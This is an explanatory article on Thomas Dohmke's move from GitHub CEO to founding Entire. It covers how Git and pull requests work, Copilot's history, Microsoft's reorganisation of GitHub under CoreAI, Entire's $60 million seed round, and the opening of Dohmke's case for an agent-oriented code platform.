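# Thomas Dohmke's Move from GitHub CEO to Founder of Entire

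## Who is Thomas Dohmke, and what does GitHub do?

Thomas Dohmke is a German software developer and executive who became chief executive of GitHub in November 2021. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a service where programmers store code and work on it together. In August 2025 Dohmke announced that he would resign to found a company. He unveiled the company, Entire, in February 2026, and on 26 October 2026 it opened a platform for hosting and reviewing code, which it pitches as an alternative to GitHub (Bishop, *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*, 2026). Anyone can sign up, though Cornelißen, citing the German news site heise, described the platform as still a preview (*Entire öffnet Forge*, 2026).

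GitHub and Entire both run on Git, a free program that neither owns, and sell services around it. The line between Git and those services is easiest to see by following one small change to a program from a developer's machine to the finished code.

### One change, from laptop to merged code

Git is a version control system, which records the history of a body of code so that people can see who changed what and return to any earlier state. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made the first entry in Git on 7 April 2005. He wrote Git in about ten days, according to GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025), after a licensing dispute ended the Linux developers' access to BitKeeper, the proprietary tool they had relied on. A repository is a project's files together with their recorded history.

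Suppose a program stops waiting for a slow server after five seconds, and a developer wants it to wait for ten. She starts by cloning the repository, which copies it from a server to her own machine. GitHub's *About Git* explains that the clone contains the project's complete history as well as its current files. Git is called a "distributed" system because every developer has this full copy. She then creates a branch, a separate line of development, so that she can work without changing the main version until she is ready. She changes the 5 to a 10 and selects which edited files to include in the next entry in the project's history, a step called staging.

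Then she commits. A commit is one recorded change to the repository, but Git stores it as a snapshot of the entire project. The handbook on Git's website contrasts this with older systems such as Subversion, which kept a base version of each file and the changes made to it over time. If a file has not changed, Git saves space by storing a link to the identical copy it already has. Git identifies what it stores by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from the contents. Different contents give a different hash, so nobody can alter an old file without Git detecting it.

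The developer has not needed a network connection since she finished cloning the repository. She could have made and committed the change on a plane, to use the handbook's example. Her colleagues won't know about it until she pushes, which sends her new commits to the server's copy of the repository.

Git has done most of its work by this point. It keeps the history, holds branches side by side, merges them, and moves commits between copies of a repository. Any machine that supports the Git protocol can host the shared copy, and GitHub is just the most popular place to put one, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. But Git doesn't provide a web page where colleagues can argue about ten seconds versus eight, or a rule about whose approval the change needs.

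GitHub adds those things, chiefly through the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, with a page where people review and discuss it. In the workflow GitHub recommends, the developer opens a pull request from her branch and briefly summarizes what she changed and which problem it solves. The page shows the edited lines. If the project uses continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests code each time it changes, the page also shows any failed tests before the changes are merged. A colleague reviews the edit and comments on specific lines. The developer responds by pushing another commit, which updates the pull request automatically.

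A team can set its repository to block a merge until a certain number of people, or a particular group, have approved it. After they approve, the developer merges her branch, and the ten-second wait becomes part of the program for everyone. GitHub keeps the comments along with the commits, so a newcomer who wonders three years later why the wait is ten seconds can read the original discussion.

This works for colleagues, who have permission to push to the same repository. Most contributors to open-source software start out without that permission. On GitHub, they can instead create a fork, which is a copy of the project under their own account. They change the fork and open a pull request back to the original project, whose maintainers can accept or reject the work. In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke said this appeals to open-source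 developers because they often know nothing about a collaborator except a username and the code on offer. Companies with isolated departments wanted to work the same way, he argued, and so GitHub became both the home of open source and a place where businesses build private software.

Programmers call this kind of service a forge, after SourceForge, an early example. GitHub avoids the word. Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive whose division now includes GitHub, prefers "end-to-end software delivery system", which he used in *GitHub Universe 2026* (Parikh, 2026) to describe the company's ambitions. Entire uses "forge" in the headline of its home page, *The Git forge for agents*, which advertises a forge for "agent-human collaboration". The new platform has the same basic abilities as GitHub, according to Kelly (2026) in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*,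 so most of the steps above apply to both.

The agents in that headline are coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent asked for the ten-second wait can find the right file, edit it, run the tests, commit, push and open the pull request on its own. It uses the same Git commands a person would. Willison notes that it can search years of old commits without network traffic, because a clone contains the full history.

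Dolezal (2026) observes in *Git with the times* that the edited lines show what an agent changed, but a person still has to decide whether those edits meet the goal. There is a lot to decide about, because GitHub counted 2.9 billion commits a month in August 2026, twice as many as in April. Dohmke complains that agents now fill the pull request page with comments that only other agents read.

### From East Berlin to GitHub

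Dohmke comes from East Berlin and was about eleven when the Wall fell. He told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that he first encountered a computer in his school's geography lab, and that he and a friend had to learn some Basic, a simple programming language, just to load a program. After the Wall came down, he bought a Commodore 64 and later a PC. As a teenager, he started a company that made software for insurance agents, many of whom still worked on paper. He studied computer engineering at the Technische Universität Berlin, took a doctorate in mechanical engineering at the University of Glasgow, and worked for Mercedes in southern Germany.

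In 2011 Dohmke co-founded HockeyApp in Stuttgart and was its chief executive. HockeyApp delivered unfinished versions of phone apps to testers and sent developers reports on what went wrong when the apps crashed, which solved a problem he had run into as a developer. When he and his partners sold the company to Microsoft, Channel Futures' *Microsoft Buys HockeyApp for Mobile Development Services* quoted a blog post in which they wrote that they had meant to "always stay indie".

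Microsoft (2014) announced its purchase of HockeyApp in a post on 11 December 2014, and the press covered it the same day, though some accounts of Dohmke's career date the sale to 2015. Microsoft did not disclose the price, according to The Register's *Microsoft shells out the pucks for analytics firm HockeyApp* (2014). It wanted HockeyApp's crash reports for Application Insights, its tool for monitoring software performance, which was weak on iPhones and Android phones. Microsoft said it would combine the two products.

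Dohmke moved to the United States with his family and stayed at Microsoft for more than ten years. In his first job there, he continued his earlier work, managing the team behind HockeyApp, its successor Visual Studio App Center, and several other tools for mobile app developers, according to Neowin's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke is leaving Microsoft* (2025).

Dohmke's boss in those years, Nat Friedman, ran Microsoft's mobile developer tools and had the idea of buying GitHub. Microsoft announced the $7.5 billion deal on 4 June 2018 and completed it that October. Accounts of Dohmke's part in it vary. His interviewer at Sequoia credited him with a pivotal role in sponsoring the purchase. Dohmke replied that Friedman and a few people on his team had worked out how to pitch it to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and to the board, and that he himself became the "deal integration manager"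 once it was public. The person in that job makes sure that the lawyers, the finance and personnel departments and the engineers are ready, and gets the deal past the regulators. In his 2025 farewell letter, Dohmke wrote of "running the acquisition of GitHub alongside Nat Friedman", which suggests a larger role but may well refer to the same work.

When Friedman became GitHub's chief executive, Dohmke went with him. Dohmke led the work to make private repositories, which GitHub had charged for, free for developers, and he became chief product officer in 2021. That November Friedman resigned and, in a letter to staff that GitHub published, named Dohmke as chief executive from the 15th. Friedman said he was going back to his "startup roots", a reason Dohmke gave in nearly the same words for his own departure almost four years later.

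### Copilot, from autocompletion to agents

The product most closely tied to Dohmke's time as CEO is GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, though it predates his tenure. Microsoft's original case for buying GitHub included one small paragraph about AI, which Dohmke remembers as more of a moonshot than a plan. Copilot itself began in June 2020, on a video call during lockdown, when GitHub had early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. An employee named Oege de Moor typed requests into it while the others watched, and the model produced code with correct syntax.

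GitHub then tested how good the model was. Senior engineers submitted coding exercises like those used in job interviews, and the researchers also collected Python functions from open-source projects. OpenAI trained the model further on code. By August 2020 it could solve 92 percent of the exercises and reproduce working versions of about 52 percent of the real functions. Dohmke attributes the gap to the fact that interview exercises spell out exactly what the code should do, which functions in real projects usually don't. The lower figure is the better guide to daily work, and it was still high enough for GitHub to conclude that it could build a product.

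The first Copilot worked inside the editor, the program in which developers write code, and only suggested how to finish what they were typing. A developer could write a comment describing a sorting routine, or just the routine's first line, and Copilot would suggest the next ten lines. Dohmke thinks putting Copilot in the editor mattered almost as much as the model did, because developers didn't have to change how they worked. GitHub gave it to its own engineers in early 2021 and then released a public preview. When the team reported that Copilot was writing 25 percent of the Python code in files where people had switched it on, management told them to check the data. In June 2022, in his first keynote as chief executive, Dohmke put the share at 40 percent and predicted 80 percent within five years. The 25 and 40 percent figures are GitHub's own measurements, and they exclude files where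 the developer had Copilot turned off.

According to Sequoia's summary of the 2024 interview, Copilot accounted for more than 40 percent of GitHub's revenue growth. Dohmke was already thinking well beyond autocompletion. In the same interview, he estimated that AI agents might handle half of all software engineering tasks by 2025 and 90 percent by 2028.

Copilot moved in that direction in stages. GitHub added a chat window where developers could ask questions about their code, then features that reviewed code and fixed faults in it. Copilot initially used only OpenAI's models, but GitHub later added models from Anthropic and Google. During Dohmke's last year, GitHub introduced two kinds of agent. One works in the editor while the developer watches. The other runs on GitHub itself and works on an assigned task while the developer does something else. It submits the finished work as a pull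 request, the format Dohmke later founded Entire to replace.

Dohmke summed up his tenure in his farewell letter, published on GitHub's blog in August 2025. GitHub then had over 150 million developers, up from the 73 million Friedman had reported in November 2021, and more than a billion repositories and forks. Its CI service, GitHub Actions, ran for 3 billion minutes a month, 64 percent more than a year earlier. Copilot had over 20 million users, but Dohmke did not define "users", and GitHub already offered a free version, so the figure doesn't show how many people paid for Copilot or used it in a given month. All of these numbers come from the company, and the letter was meant to reassure its staff. Even so, the doubling in developers is hard to dispute, and it gives an idea of the size of the business Dohmke was about to leave and then compete with.

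## Why did Dohmke leave GitHub, and who runs it now?

Dohmke said he left because he wanted to found a company again. Microsoft's tightening control over GitHub may also have contributed to his departure. The order of events is consistent with that, but his own statements don't confirm it. Microsoft did not appoint another chief executive. It divided his duties among executives in CoreAI, the division it formed in January 2025 under Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive, to build AI platforms and tools. By late 2026, Parikh was the one presenting GitHub's plans to the public.

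### The two memos of 11 August 2025

On 7 August 2025, The Verge's podcast *Decoder* released an hour-long interview with Dohmke, which Metacast's *GitHub's CEO says AI coding is ‘here to stay’* (2025) describes as covering AI coding and the fierce competition to sell it. The guest host, Heath, introduced him as GitHub's chief executive and said that much of the excitement had moved from Copilot to newer products such as Cursor and Windsurf.

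Four days later, on a Monday morning, Dohmke wrote to GitHub's staff that he was stepping down. He also posted the letter on GitHub's blog under the title "Auf Wiedersehen, GitHub". He explained his decision in one sentence, saying that his "startup roots" had "begun tugging on" him and that he had decided to become a founder again. He did not name the new company or describe what it would make. Most of the letter is about what GitHub had achieved, and it contains no complaint about Microsoft.

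Dohmke promised to stay "through the end of 2025 to help guide the transition". His only statements about GitHub's future were that the company and its leadership team would carry on as part of CoreAI and that more details would follow.

Parikh supplied those details in a second memo the same day. Both memos went first to the news site Axios. According to Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down*, Microsoft chose not to replace Dohmke directly and instead had GitHub's leaders report to several Microsoft executives. Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, took charge of GitHub's revenue, engineering and support. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, would report to Asha Sharma, a vice president responsible for Microsoft's AI platform. Parikh told staff that GitHub's leadership team would "continue to shape the path ahead".

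ITPro's *What Thomas Dohmke’s departure means for GitHub* relays a slightly different account of Parikh's memo from CNBC, in which all the remaining GitHub executives would report to Liuson. The two accounts are consistent if Rodriguez was the exception, as Axios described him.

In practice, this split GitHub's management in two. Rodriguez's product team, which decides what GitHub should build, now answered to Sharma, while the engineers who build it and the people who sell it answered to Liuson. After August, nobody inside GitHub had authority over both product and engineering, so nobody there could settle a dispute between them as Dohmke could have.

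### How far GitHub's independence had already shrunk

GitHub had been losing rank on Microsoft's organization chart for years, although it presented itself to customers with its own brand and chief executive. Axios was describing that public presentation when it wrote that GitHub had "operated largely independently" since Microsoft bought it in 2018.

Friedman, Dohmke's predecessor, had reported to Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's executive vice president for cloud and AI. When Microsoft named Dohmke CEO of GitHub in November 2021, it also promoted Liuson to president of the developer division and had Dohmke report to her, GeekWire reported at the time. Liuson's division makes Visual Studio and .NET, Microsoft's own tools for programmers. In early 2025, Microsoft created CoreAI and Liuson began reporting to Parikh, according to a Verge article by Tom Warren excerpted on the blog mjtsai (2025).

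| Period | Chief executive of GitHub | Who supervised GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to November 2021 | Nat Friedman | Scott Guthrie |
| November 2021 to early 2025 | Thomas Dohmke | Julia Liuson |
| Early 2025 to August 2025 | Thomas Dohmke | Julia Liuson, who reported to Jay Parikh |
| From August 2025 | None | Asha Sharma for product and Julia Liuson for the rest, both in CoreAI |

When Dohmke resigned, he had already been reporting to Parikh through Liuson for months. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025) adds that CoreAI was already developing technology for Copilot. The August memo removed one layer of management and left the people above it in place. For that reason, it was unclear whether ending the chief executive's post would change much about how GitHub operates or what it makes, according to *GitHub will be folded into Microsoft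 proper as CEO steps down*, a press report on the resignation.

In his first post as chief executive, *Building the next phase of GitHub, together*, Dohmke (2021) promised that GitHub would always support developers' choice of "any language, license, tool, platform, or cloud". That promise mattered because Microsoft sells its own tools, platforms and cloud computing service, Azure, and many of GitHub's customers use Microsoft's competitors. By 2025, Axios considered GitHub increasingly important to Microsoft's efforts to attract developers to Windows and Azure. After Dohmke left, GitHub no longer had a single leader whose whole job was to weigh that promise against what Microsoft wanted.

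### Did he jump, or did Microsoft push him?

Dohmke has explained his departure consistently at least three times, first in his letter to staff. In a December 2025 interview, which the news site Implicator.ai published in February 2026, he said that there had been no conflict, that the decision "had ripened", and that he wanted to build a company himself. He told The New Stack, a publication for software developers, much the same when he unveiled Entire, saying that after more than ten years at Microsoft, he "felt like the itch to be a founder again" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2026).

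His history makes this believable. He had started a software company as a teenager and co-founded HockeyApp, and by 2025 he had worked at Microsoft for longer than he had run HockeyApp. Friedman also came to Microsoft when it bought his startup, the mobile tools company Xamarin, and he also left GitHub to return to startups. He left in 2021, more than three years before CoreAI existed, so a GitHub CEO can evidently want to leave without a reorganization.

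The other reading links Dohmke's departure to the reorganization. In *So GitHub's CEO is stepping down*, a developer who blogs as noelzappy wrote that an executive leaving to found a company was no great event, but that alongside GitHub's move into CoreAI it began to look like "more than just a career move". In the headline of *GitHub CEO resigns*, TechRadar asked whether the resignation was the latest sign of Microsoft absorbing GitHub. Neither said that Microsoft forced Dohmke out, but a reader of either could easily suspect that he left because he had less and less of a company to run.

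TechRadar's best evidence is the January 2025 memo in which Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella announced a new division, CoreAI. Nadella wrote that the division's work would include building out GitHub Copilot, and told staff that "internal organizational boundaries are meaningless" to customers and competitors. The chief executive of a subsidiary could reasonably take that as a warning. Dohmke resigned seven months later, and Microsoft eliminated his position the same day.

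TechRadar also noted that Dohmke's letter expressed pride in what GitHub had built as a "remote-first organization". Microsoft was reportedly considering requiring more office days at the time, and TechRadar wondered whether the phrase was a dig, though it said this was unclear. The phrase is weak evidence of a quarrel, since Dohmke seems to sincerely favor remote work and has made Entire remote-first too.

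Either Dohmke decided to leave and Microsoft then saw no need for a successor, or Microsoft planned to do without a chief executive and Dohmke left because of it. Outsiders don't know which decision came first, and both explanations fit the two memos sent on the same Monday. Dohmke mentioned CoreAI in his letter, and Parikh had a new structure ready within hours, so the two sides must have discussed the change beforehand. The memos don't show who raised it first.

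Dohmke's later account supports the first story. He recalls telling Nadella that he wanted to found a company, and Nadella asking him to "keep pushing until your last day", which would mean the resignation was his idea. He also seems to have remained on good terms with Microsoft in the months that followed. He agreed to stay and help with the handover, and Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, invested in Entire.

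That friendliness also gives him a reason to be discreet. He wrote the letter as a Microsoft employee addressing worried colleagues. If he kept to his schedule, he was still at Microsoft when he gave the December interview. By the time he spoke to The New Stack, Microsoft had invested in his company. Given those ties, he would probably describe his departure as amicable whether or not it was, so the agreement among his three accounts is weaker evidence than it first appears. However, Axios, SiliconANGLE and TechRadar quoted nobody from either company who described a dispute.

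The reporting lines also count against the idea that a sudden loss of independence pushed him out. Dohmke never had Friedman's independence. He took the job knowing he would report to the developer division, and he stayed for almost four years. What changed in 2025 was who his boss reported to and how much say that person had over Copilot. This could have annoyed him, and it could also have made an old wish to run his own company more pressing. He could have had both motives without being able to say how much each mattered. But only the wish to run his own company is on record, and he denies there was a conflict.

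### When he stopped running GitHub

Reports disagree about when Dohmke stopped being chief executive. TechRadar wrote that he would stay in the post until the end of 2025. Warren wrote in August that GitHub "no longer has a single leader, or CEO". SiliconANGLE said only that Dohmke would remain at GitHub until the end of the year. His letter supports SiliconANGLE's wording, because he promised to stay and help with the transition but did not say whether he would keep his title or authority.

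The evidence suggests that he gave up both well before December. One version of GitHub's *Our leadership* page lists ten executives. Dohmke isn't one of them, and nobody has the title of chief executive. The page has a banner selling tickets for the company's Universe conference at the end of October 2025, and GitHub must have published this version after the resignation and before the conference. It seems to have edited the page in a hurry, as the list still includes a chief of staff "for the Office of the CEO", whose biography describes her as a trusted partner to the CEO. The list also includes Jared Palmer, whose title at GitHub was senior vice president of "CoreAI Product".

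Dohmke announced his resignation on 11 August 2025, had dropped off GitHub's list of leaders by late October, and planned to remain an employee until the end of December. Accounts that say he "left in August" are using the date of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Former GitHub CEO’s New Company Aims to Sync AI, Human Coders* (2026) correctly says that in August he announced he would be leaving.

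When he began work on Entire is less clear. Bloomberg's story appeared on 10 February 2026, less than six weeks after his planned last day. By then Dohmke had raised $60 million and had a first product ready for release, and Redmond Channel Partner counted 15 employees two days later. Few founders could do all of that in six weeks starting from nothing. He probably did some of the groundwork during his last months at Microsoft, when he no longer ran GitHub from day to day and Microsoft already knew he meant to start a company. This is an inference from the timing, and he may have had help from people who were free to start earlier.

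### Who has run GitHub since

The arrangement in Parikh's memo lasted less than a year. On 20 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Sharma, to whom Rodriguez had reported for six months, would become chief executive of its gaming business, which makes the Xbox. Sharma later brought more senior people into Xbox from CoreAI, the division that had taken over GitHub, according to Neowin's *More executives from Microsoft's CoreAI group joins Xbox leadership roles*.

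Liuson was the next to leave, announcing her retirement in April 2026 after 34 years at Microsoft. In her memo to staff, quoted in *Microsoft’s executive shake-up continues as developer division chief resigns* (Warren, 2026), she said she had told Nadella and Parikh in January that the timing felt right. She would run the developer division until the end of June and then advise Parikh. Warren did not know whether anyone would replace her or whether her teams would report to Parikh. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had not publicly named a successor, and quoted a spokesperson who said the company's strategy for developers and AI was unchanged.

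By July 2026, both people who had taken over Dohmke's duties had left those roles. Microsoft had still not filled Dohmke's post when Warren wrote in April, and Warren described GitHub's leadership team as reporting directly to CoreAI. Parikh was the only senior executive named in the August memo who still held the same position above GitHub.

There was much less turnover one level down. Three executives from the autumn 2025 list were still in their jobs a year later:

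- Kyle Daigle, the chief operating officer, has worked at GitHub since 2013. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reported in October 2026 that he had also taken charge of marketing to developers across the whole of Microsoft.
- Vladimir Fedorov, the chief technology officer, leads GitHub's engineers. He spent 12 years at Facebook and co-founded a data privacy startup before he joined. He was still in the post when DeveloperZine's *「エージェントにプロダクトへの思いは引き継げない」* interviewed him for its coverage of Universe 2026.
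- Rodriguez remained chief product officer when Turing Post interviewed him in 2026 about how coding agents were changing GitHub. He also oversees the strategy for Copilot.

Daigle's second job shows how GitHub and its parent, Microsoft, have grown together, because he now has duties at both. GitHub is also moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Daigle told Foley that the migration was about 60 percent complete and that GitHub was carrying it out while dealing with outages and a shortage of capacity. GitHub itself will depend on Azure, but this doesn't break Dohmke's 2021 promise, since developers can still run their own software on any cloud.

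GitHub's change in leadership was visible at Universe 2026, its annual conference, which opened in San Francisco on 28 October, two days after Entire opened its platform. As GitHub's new chief executive in November 2021, Dohmke had set out the company's next phase on its blog. The equivalent post at Universe 2026, with GitHub's plans for "every layer of the stack", appeared under the name of Parikh, the head of a Microsoft division. There has been no sign since then of a new chief executive for GitHub.

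## How was Entire founded and funded?

Dohmke built Entire out of public view and announced it on 10 February 2026, along with $60 million in funding and its first product, a free tool that records what coding agents do. Investors valued the company at $300 million even though its planned code-hosting platform was not due until later that year. They included M12, Microsoft's venture capital arm.

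### Setting up the company

Entire's *Privacy Policy* (2026) identifies the business as Entire Inc, registered in Delaware, where many American companies register even if they operate elsewhere. It gives no date of incorporation, so it doesn't show whether Dohmke formed the company while he was still a Microsoft employee.

WeAreDevelopers' conference biography, *Thomas Dohmke*, gives his title at Entire at the top, but the text below still describes him as "currently working on a new startup in this space". That line probably dates from the months before the announcement, when the company had no public name.

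GeekWire reports that Dohmke is based in Bellevue, Washington, near Microsoft's headquarters. His first employees worked remotely across the United States, Europe and Australia. Several had built developer tools at GitHub or at Atlassian, the Australian company that makes the project-tracking program Jira.

According to Entire's team page, two to four people form a team around a project with a deadline and disband when it is done. The company relies on judgment and "taste" rather than A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. Everyone takes turns being on call for emergencies. Entire hires around the world partly so that those shifts can fall in somebody's daytime, which is useful because it wants to host other people's code at all hours. The whole staff meets in person twice a year.

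Dohmke evidently did not found Entire alone, but the company has not made clear who founded it with him. WeAreDevelopers calls him "CEO and Co-founder". The venture capital firm Madrona wrote in *The AI Era’s Developer Platform* that "he and his co-founders" came to it with the idea. Madrona doesn't name the co-founders, but it says it was the first investor to commit, so he must have had them before he had any outside money. Entire's press releases call Dohmke the chief executive and mention no other founder, and none of the 42 people on an October 2026 copy of its team page has the title of co-founder.

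The most likely candidate is Stefan Haubold, whom the page lists only under "Engineering". He founded HockeyApp with Dohmke and Michael Simmons, according to Tech Stackups' *Two GitHub Alumni Are Rebuilding Developer Tools for the AI Era*, an article that Anthropic's Claude drafted and a person edited. Haubold is fifth on the team page, after Dohmke, Georg Friedrich, Cole Driver and Kai Ramuenke. The list isn't alphabetical or sorted by department, and most of the marketing staff, whom startups tend to hire later, are near the end. If Entire lists people in the order they joined, these four were among the first to work with Dohmke there, though not necessarily as founders.

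Tech Stackups points out that coverage of Entire has used the word "co-founder" loosely, and that Dohmke did not co-found GitHub. Tom Preston-Werner, Chris Wanstrath, P.J. Hyett and Scott Chacon founded GitHub in 2007, long before Dohmke worked there.

### Who put in the money

The $60 million came from a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Felicis, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round. The lead investor usually negotiates the price, and the others buy on the same terms. Entire (2026) listed seven other investors: Madrona, M12, Basis Set, 20VC, Cherry Ventures, Picus Capital and Global Founders Capital.

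It also named five individuals and added "and others", so the list is incomplete:

- Jerry Yang co-founded Yahoo and now runs the investment firm AME Cloud Ventures.
- Olivier Pomel is chief executive of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software.
- Garry Tan is chief executive of Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups.
- Gergely Orosz writes *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers.
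- Theo Browne makes T3 Chat, an AI chat application.

GeekWire describes Orosz and Browne as "developer community voices". They can bring Entire both money and programmers' attention. They also own part of the company, which is relevant to anyone reading their opinions of it.

Entire has not published how much each investor invested. Madrona described its contribution only as "a significant check". Madrona also gets a board observer, who attends directors' meetings but normally has no vote.

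Madrona called its investment "fundamentally a bet on Thomas and his vision". Two of its investors had known Dohmke for years. Soma Somasegar had led Microsoft's purchase of HockeyApp and then worked with Dohmke in the developer division, and the other investor sat with him on the board of a startup called Spice AI. Basis Set's *Entire’s $60M Seed and the Future of Agentic Development* (2026) also cites a long acquaintance with him.

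Madrona also valued what Dohmke had learned at GitHub. It wrote that he understood what had held GitHub back and knew the profit margins, business models and partnership strategies of every major company selling AI coding tools. Madrona may have slightly overstated his record when it credited him with bringing GitHub to over 180 million developers. Dohmke put the number at over 150 million in his August 2025 farewell letter, so some of the others probably joined after he resigned.

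Dohmke's reputation mattered so much because investors had little else to judge. The product Entire released in February was free and open source, so anyone could read, copy and change its code. It was also so new that Basis Set announced it as "Entire Rewind" on the day Entire released it as Checkpoints. Madrona said it was "eyes wide open" about how hard it would be to win the market.

### What the $300 million valuation means

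A startup's valuation can mean its worth just before new money arrives (pre-money) or just after (post-money). The share of Entire that the investors bought depends on which one its valuation refers to.

If the $300 million valuation includes the $60 million raised, Entire was worth $240 million before the round, and the investors got 20 percent of the company (60/300). If it doesn't, Entire was worth $360 million after the round, and the investors got about 16.7 percent (60/360).

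| | $300 million includes the new money | $300 million excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $240 million | $300 million |
| Value after the round | $300 million | $360 million |
| Investors' share | 20% | 16.7% |
| Share left for everyone else | 80% | 83.3% |

Both calculations assume that the whole $60 million bought newly issued shares. "Everyone else" means Dohmke, any co-founders, and employees who hold shares or have been promised them. Entire has not said how that portion is divided among them.

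The published accounts don't make clear whether Entire's valuation was pre-money or post-money. Its announcement gives only "$300 million valuation". Axios' *Former GitHub CEO launches AI coding startup* reported that the round "values it at $300 million", and Bloomberg Government used almost the same words. That phrasing fits the post-money reading slightly better, because a company's value as a result of a round would normally include the cash it has just received. This is thin evidence, since reporters may have repeated the number they got from Entire, but 20 percent is the better guess for the share of the company that investors bought.

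### Was it the largest seed round in developer tools?

Felicis founder Aydin Senkut made this claim first, calling the round "the largest in developer tools history" in Entire's press release. Madrona and Basis Set repeated it as fact the same day, and Entire did so in July. All four benefit if people believe it, since Felicis, Madrona and Basis Set own shares in Entire.

GeekWire attributed the claim of a record to Felicis, and Redmond Channel Partner wrote only that the round was "one of the largest early-stage financings" in the field. Neither Felicis's statement nor the posts from Madrona and Basis Set list earlier rounds or give the size of the previous record.

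The terms "seed round" and "developer tools" in the claim are also loosely defined. A company and its investors choose what to call a round, and another startup might raise the same amount at the same stage and call it a Series A, the usual name for the next round. A startup that trains its own AI models to write code could count as a developer tools company or as an AI laboratory, and AI laboratories need far more money. Entire is in the less expensive category, since Dohmke told Axios, "We are not training models or building agents".

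A comparison with GitButler shows that Entire's round was unusual. GitButler, now run by GitHub co-founder Chacon, makes a program for working with Git and also aims at developers who use agents. According to Tech Stackups, it raised $17 million in April 2026 in a Series A led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Entire raised about three and a half times as much two months earlier, in a type of round that is normally smaller and comes before a Series A. A single comparison can't establish a record, so Redmond Channel Partner's wording is safer.

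### Why Microsoft owns part of a GitHub competitor

The Information did not distinguish M12 from its parent, Microsoft, and reported that Microsoft itself took part in the round. Microsoft therefore owns both GitHub and a small stake in a company that wants to replace it.

M12 almost certainly knew that Entire intended to compete with GitHub. On the day of the announcement, Dohmke told Axios that Entire's platform would let every developer and agent "host their code", which is GitHub's main business. Madrona went further in its post, calling GitHub "an incredibly important platform" that was "quickly becoming a legacy platform" and saying that Entire meant to replace it. In Entire's press release, M12's head, Michelle Gonzalez, praised the company for designing a new platform "from the ground up" but did not mention GitHub.

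The size of M12's stake is not public, but it is probably small. M12 did not lead the round, and eight firms and at least five individuals share the 16.7 or 20 percent stake sold to investors. Even if M12 put in a quarter of the money, or $15 million, it would own only 4 to 5 percent of Entire. None of the announcements mentions a board seat for M12, so there is no evidence that Microsoft has a say in how Dohmke runs the company.

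A stake that small would not protect Microsoft if Entire succeeded at GitHub's expense. A 5 percent stake would match the $7.5 billion that Microsoft paid for GitHub only if Entire were worth $150 billion. M12 more likely invested simply to make money, backing a founder whom Microsoft knew well. In February, Entire's product also worked alongside GitHub, and Madrona stressed that developers would not have to leave their existing repositories to use it. An investor could still see the company as an addition to GitHub, whatever it planned to become.

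Dohmke told The New Stack that he had talked with Nadella about founding a company, which makes the investment less surprising. If he remembers it correctly, Microsoft knew about his plans before his resignation became public, and M12 had around six months to consider investing.

Dohmke's account leaves open how much he told Nadella about the product. He may have mentioned wanting to start a company without saying that it would compete with Microsoft. The account also doesn't show that Nadella had anything to do with M12's decision.

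### From 15 people to more than 40

Entire planned to hire quickly from the start. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that Entire would double its team of 15, and the company announced a goal of "over 30 engineers and hundreds of agents". Tech Stackups counted 27 people in an undated article from April or later.

In July, Entire (2026) reported that it had more than 40 people in nine countries. It had added people in India, New Zealand, Britain and the Czech Republic to those in the United States, Australia, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. It planned to have 60 people by the end of the year.

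The October copy of the team page suggests that hiring then slowed. It listed 42 people, few or none more than in July, so Entire would have needed to add 18 in about two months to meet its target. However, the page may have been out of date and missing new employees.

The job titles on the page show where the money has gone. Twenty-three people work in engineering and five in "design engineering", so the company was close to its February goal of 30 engineers. It also has an engineering intern. Eight people work in marketing, communications, video or developer relations (helping programmers use a product and persuading them to adopt it). Nobody has a sales title, and the closest is Driver, who handles strategy and "GTM" ("go to market", or how a company finds its customers).

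This staffing is normal for a startup that wants users before revenue. Entire's funding announcements contain no sales figures. Madrona wrote that Dohmke intended to work with large companies as "design partners", early customers who help shape a product, while attracting open-source developers. It did not say whether any of those companies were paying.

If each employee cost $300,000 a year, a rough guess for experienced engineers, a staff of 60 would cost $18 million a year, and the $60 million seed round would cover them for a little over three years. How long the money actually lasts also depends on spending on servers and AI models, which could be high for a company that hosts code for large numbers of agents. In October 2026, the team page still listed the seed round as Entire's only funding, from the same eight firms.

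## Why did Dohmke say coding agents need a new platform?

Dohmke argues that GitHub and similar services suit people working at human speed and that coding agents have outgrown them. He made five claims on Entire's blog in February, July and October 2026: agents write more code than people can review, Git records what changed but not why, central servers slow agents down, nobody can adapt the old system, and companies should control which region holds their code. Events in 2026 largely proved him right about load but have gone against his claim that nobody can adapt the old system.

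### The argument, post by post

*Hello Entire World* (Dohmke, 2026), the announcement of 10 February, begins with the amount of code that agents produce. Dohmke wrote that developers were running fleets of agents in several windows at once, and that the agents produced code "faster than any human can reasonably understand". He attributed this to recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

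He then listed three things he thought were breaking, without giving figures for any of them. Pull requests "simply do not scale for large monorepos", which are single repositories that hold most or all of a company's code. Git kept the changes but "nothing about why" anyone made them, because an agent's prompts and reasoning disappear when the session closes. Every day, "centralized API capacity and rate limits" (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time) throttled agents.

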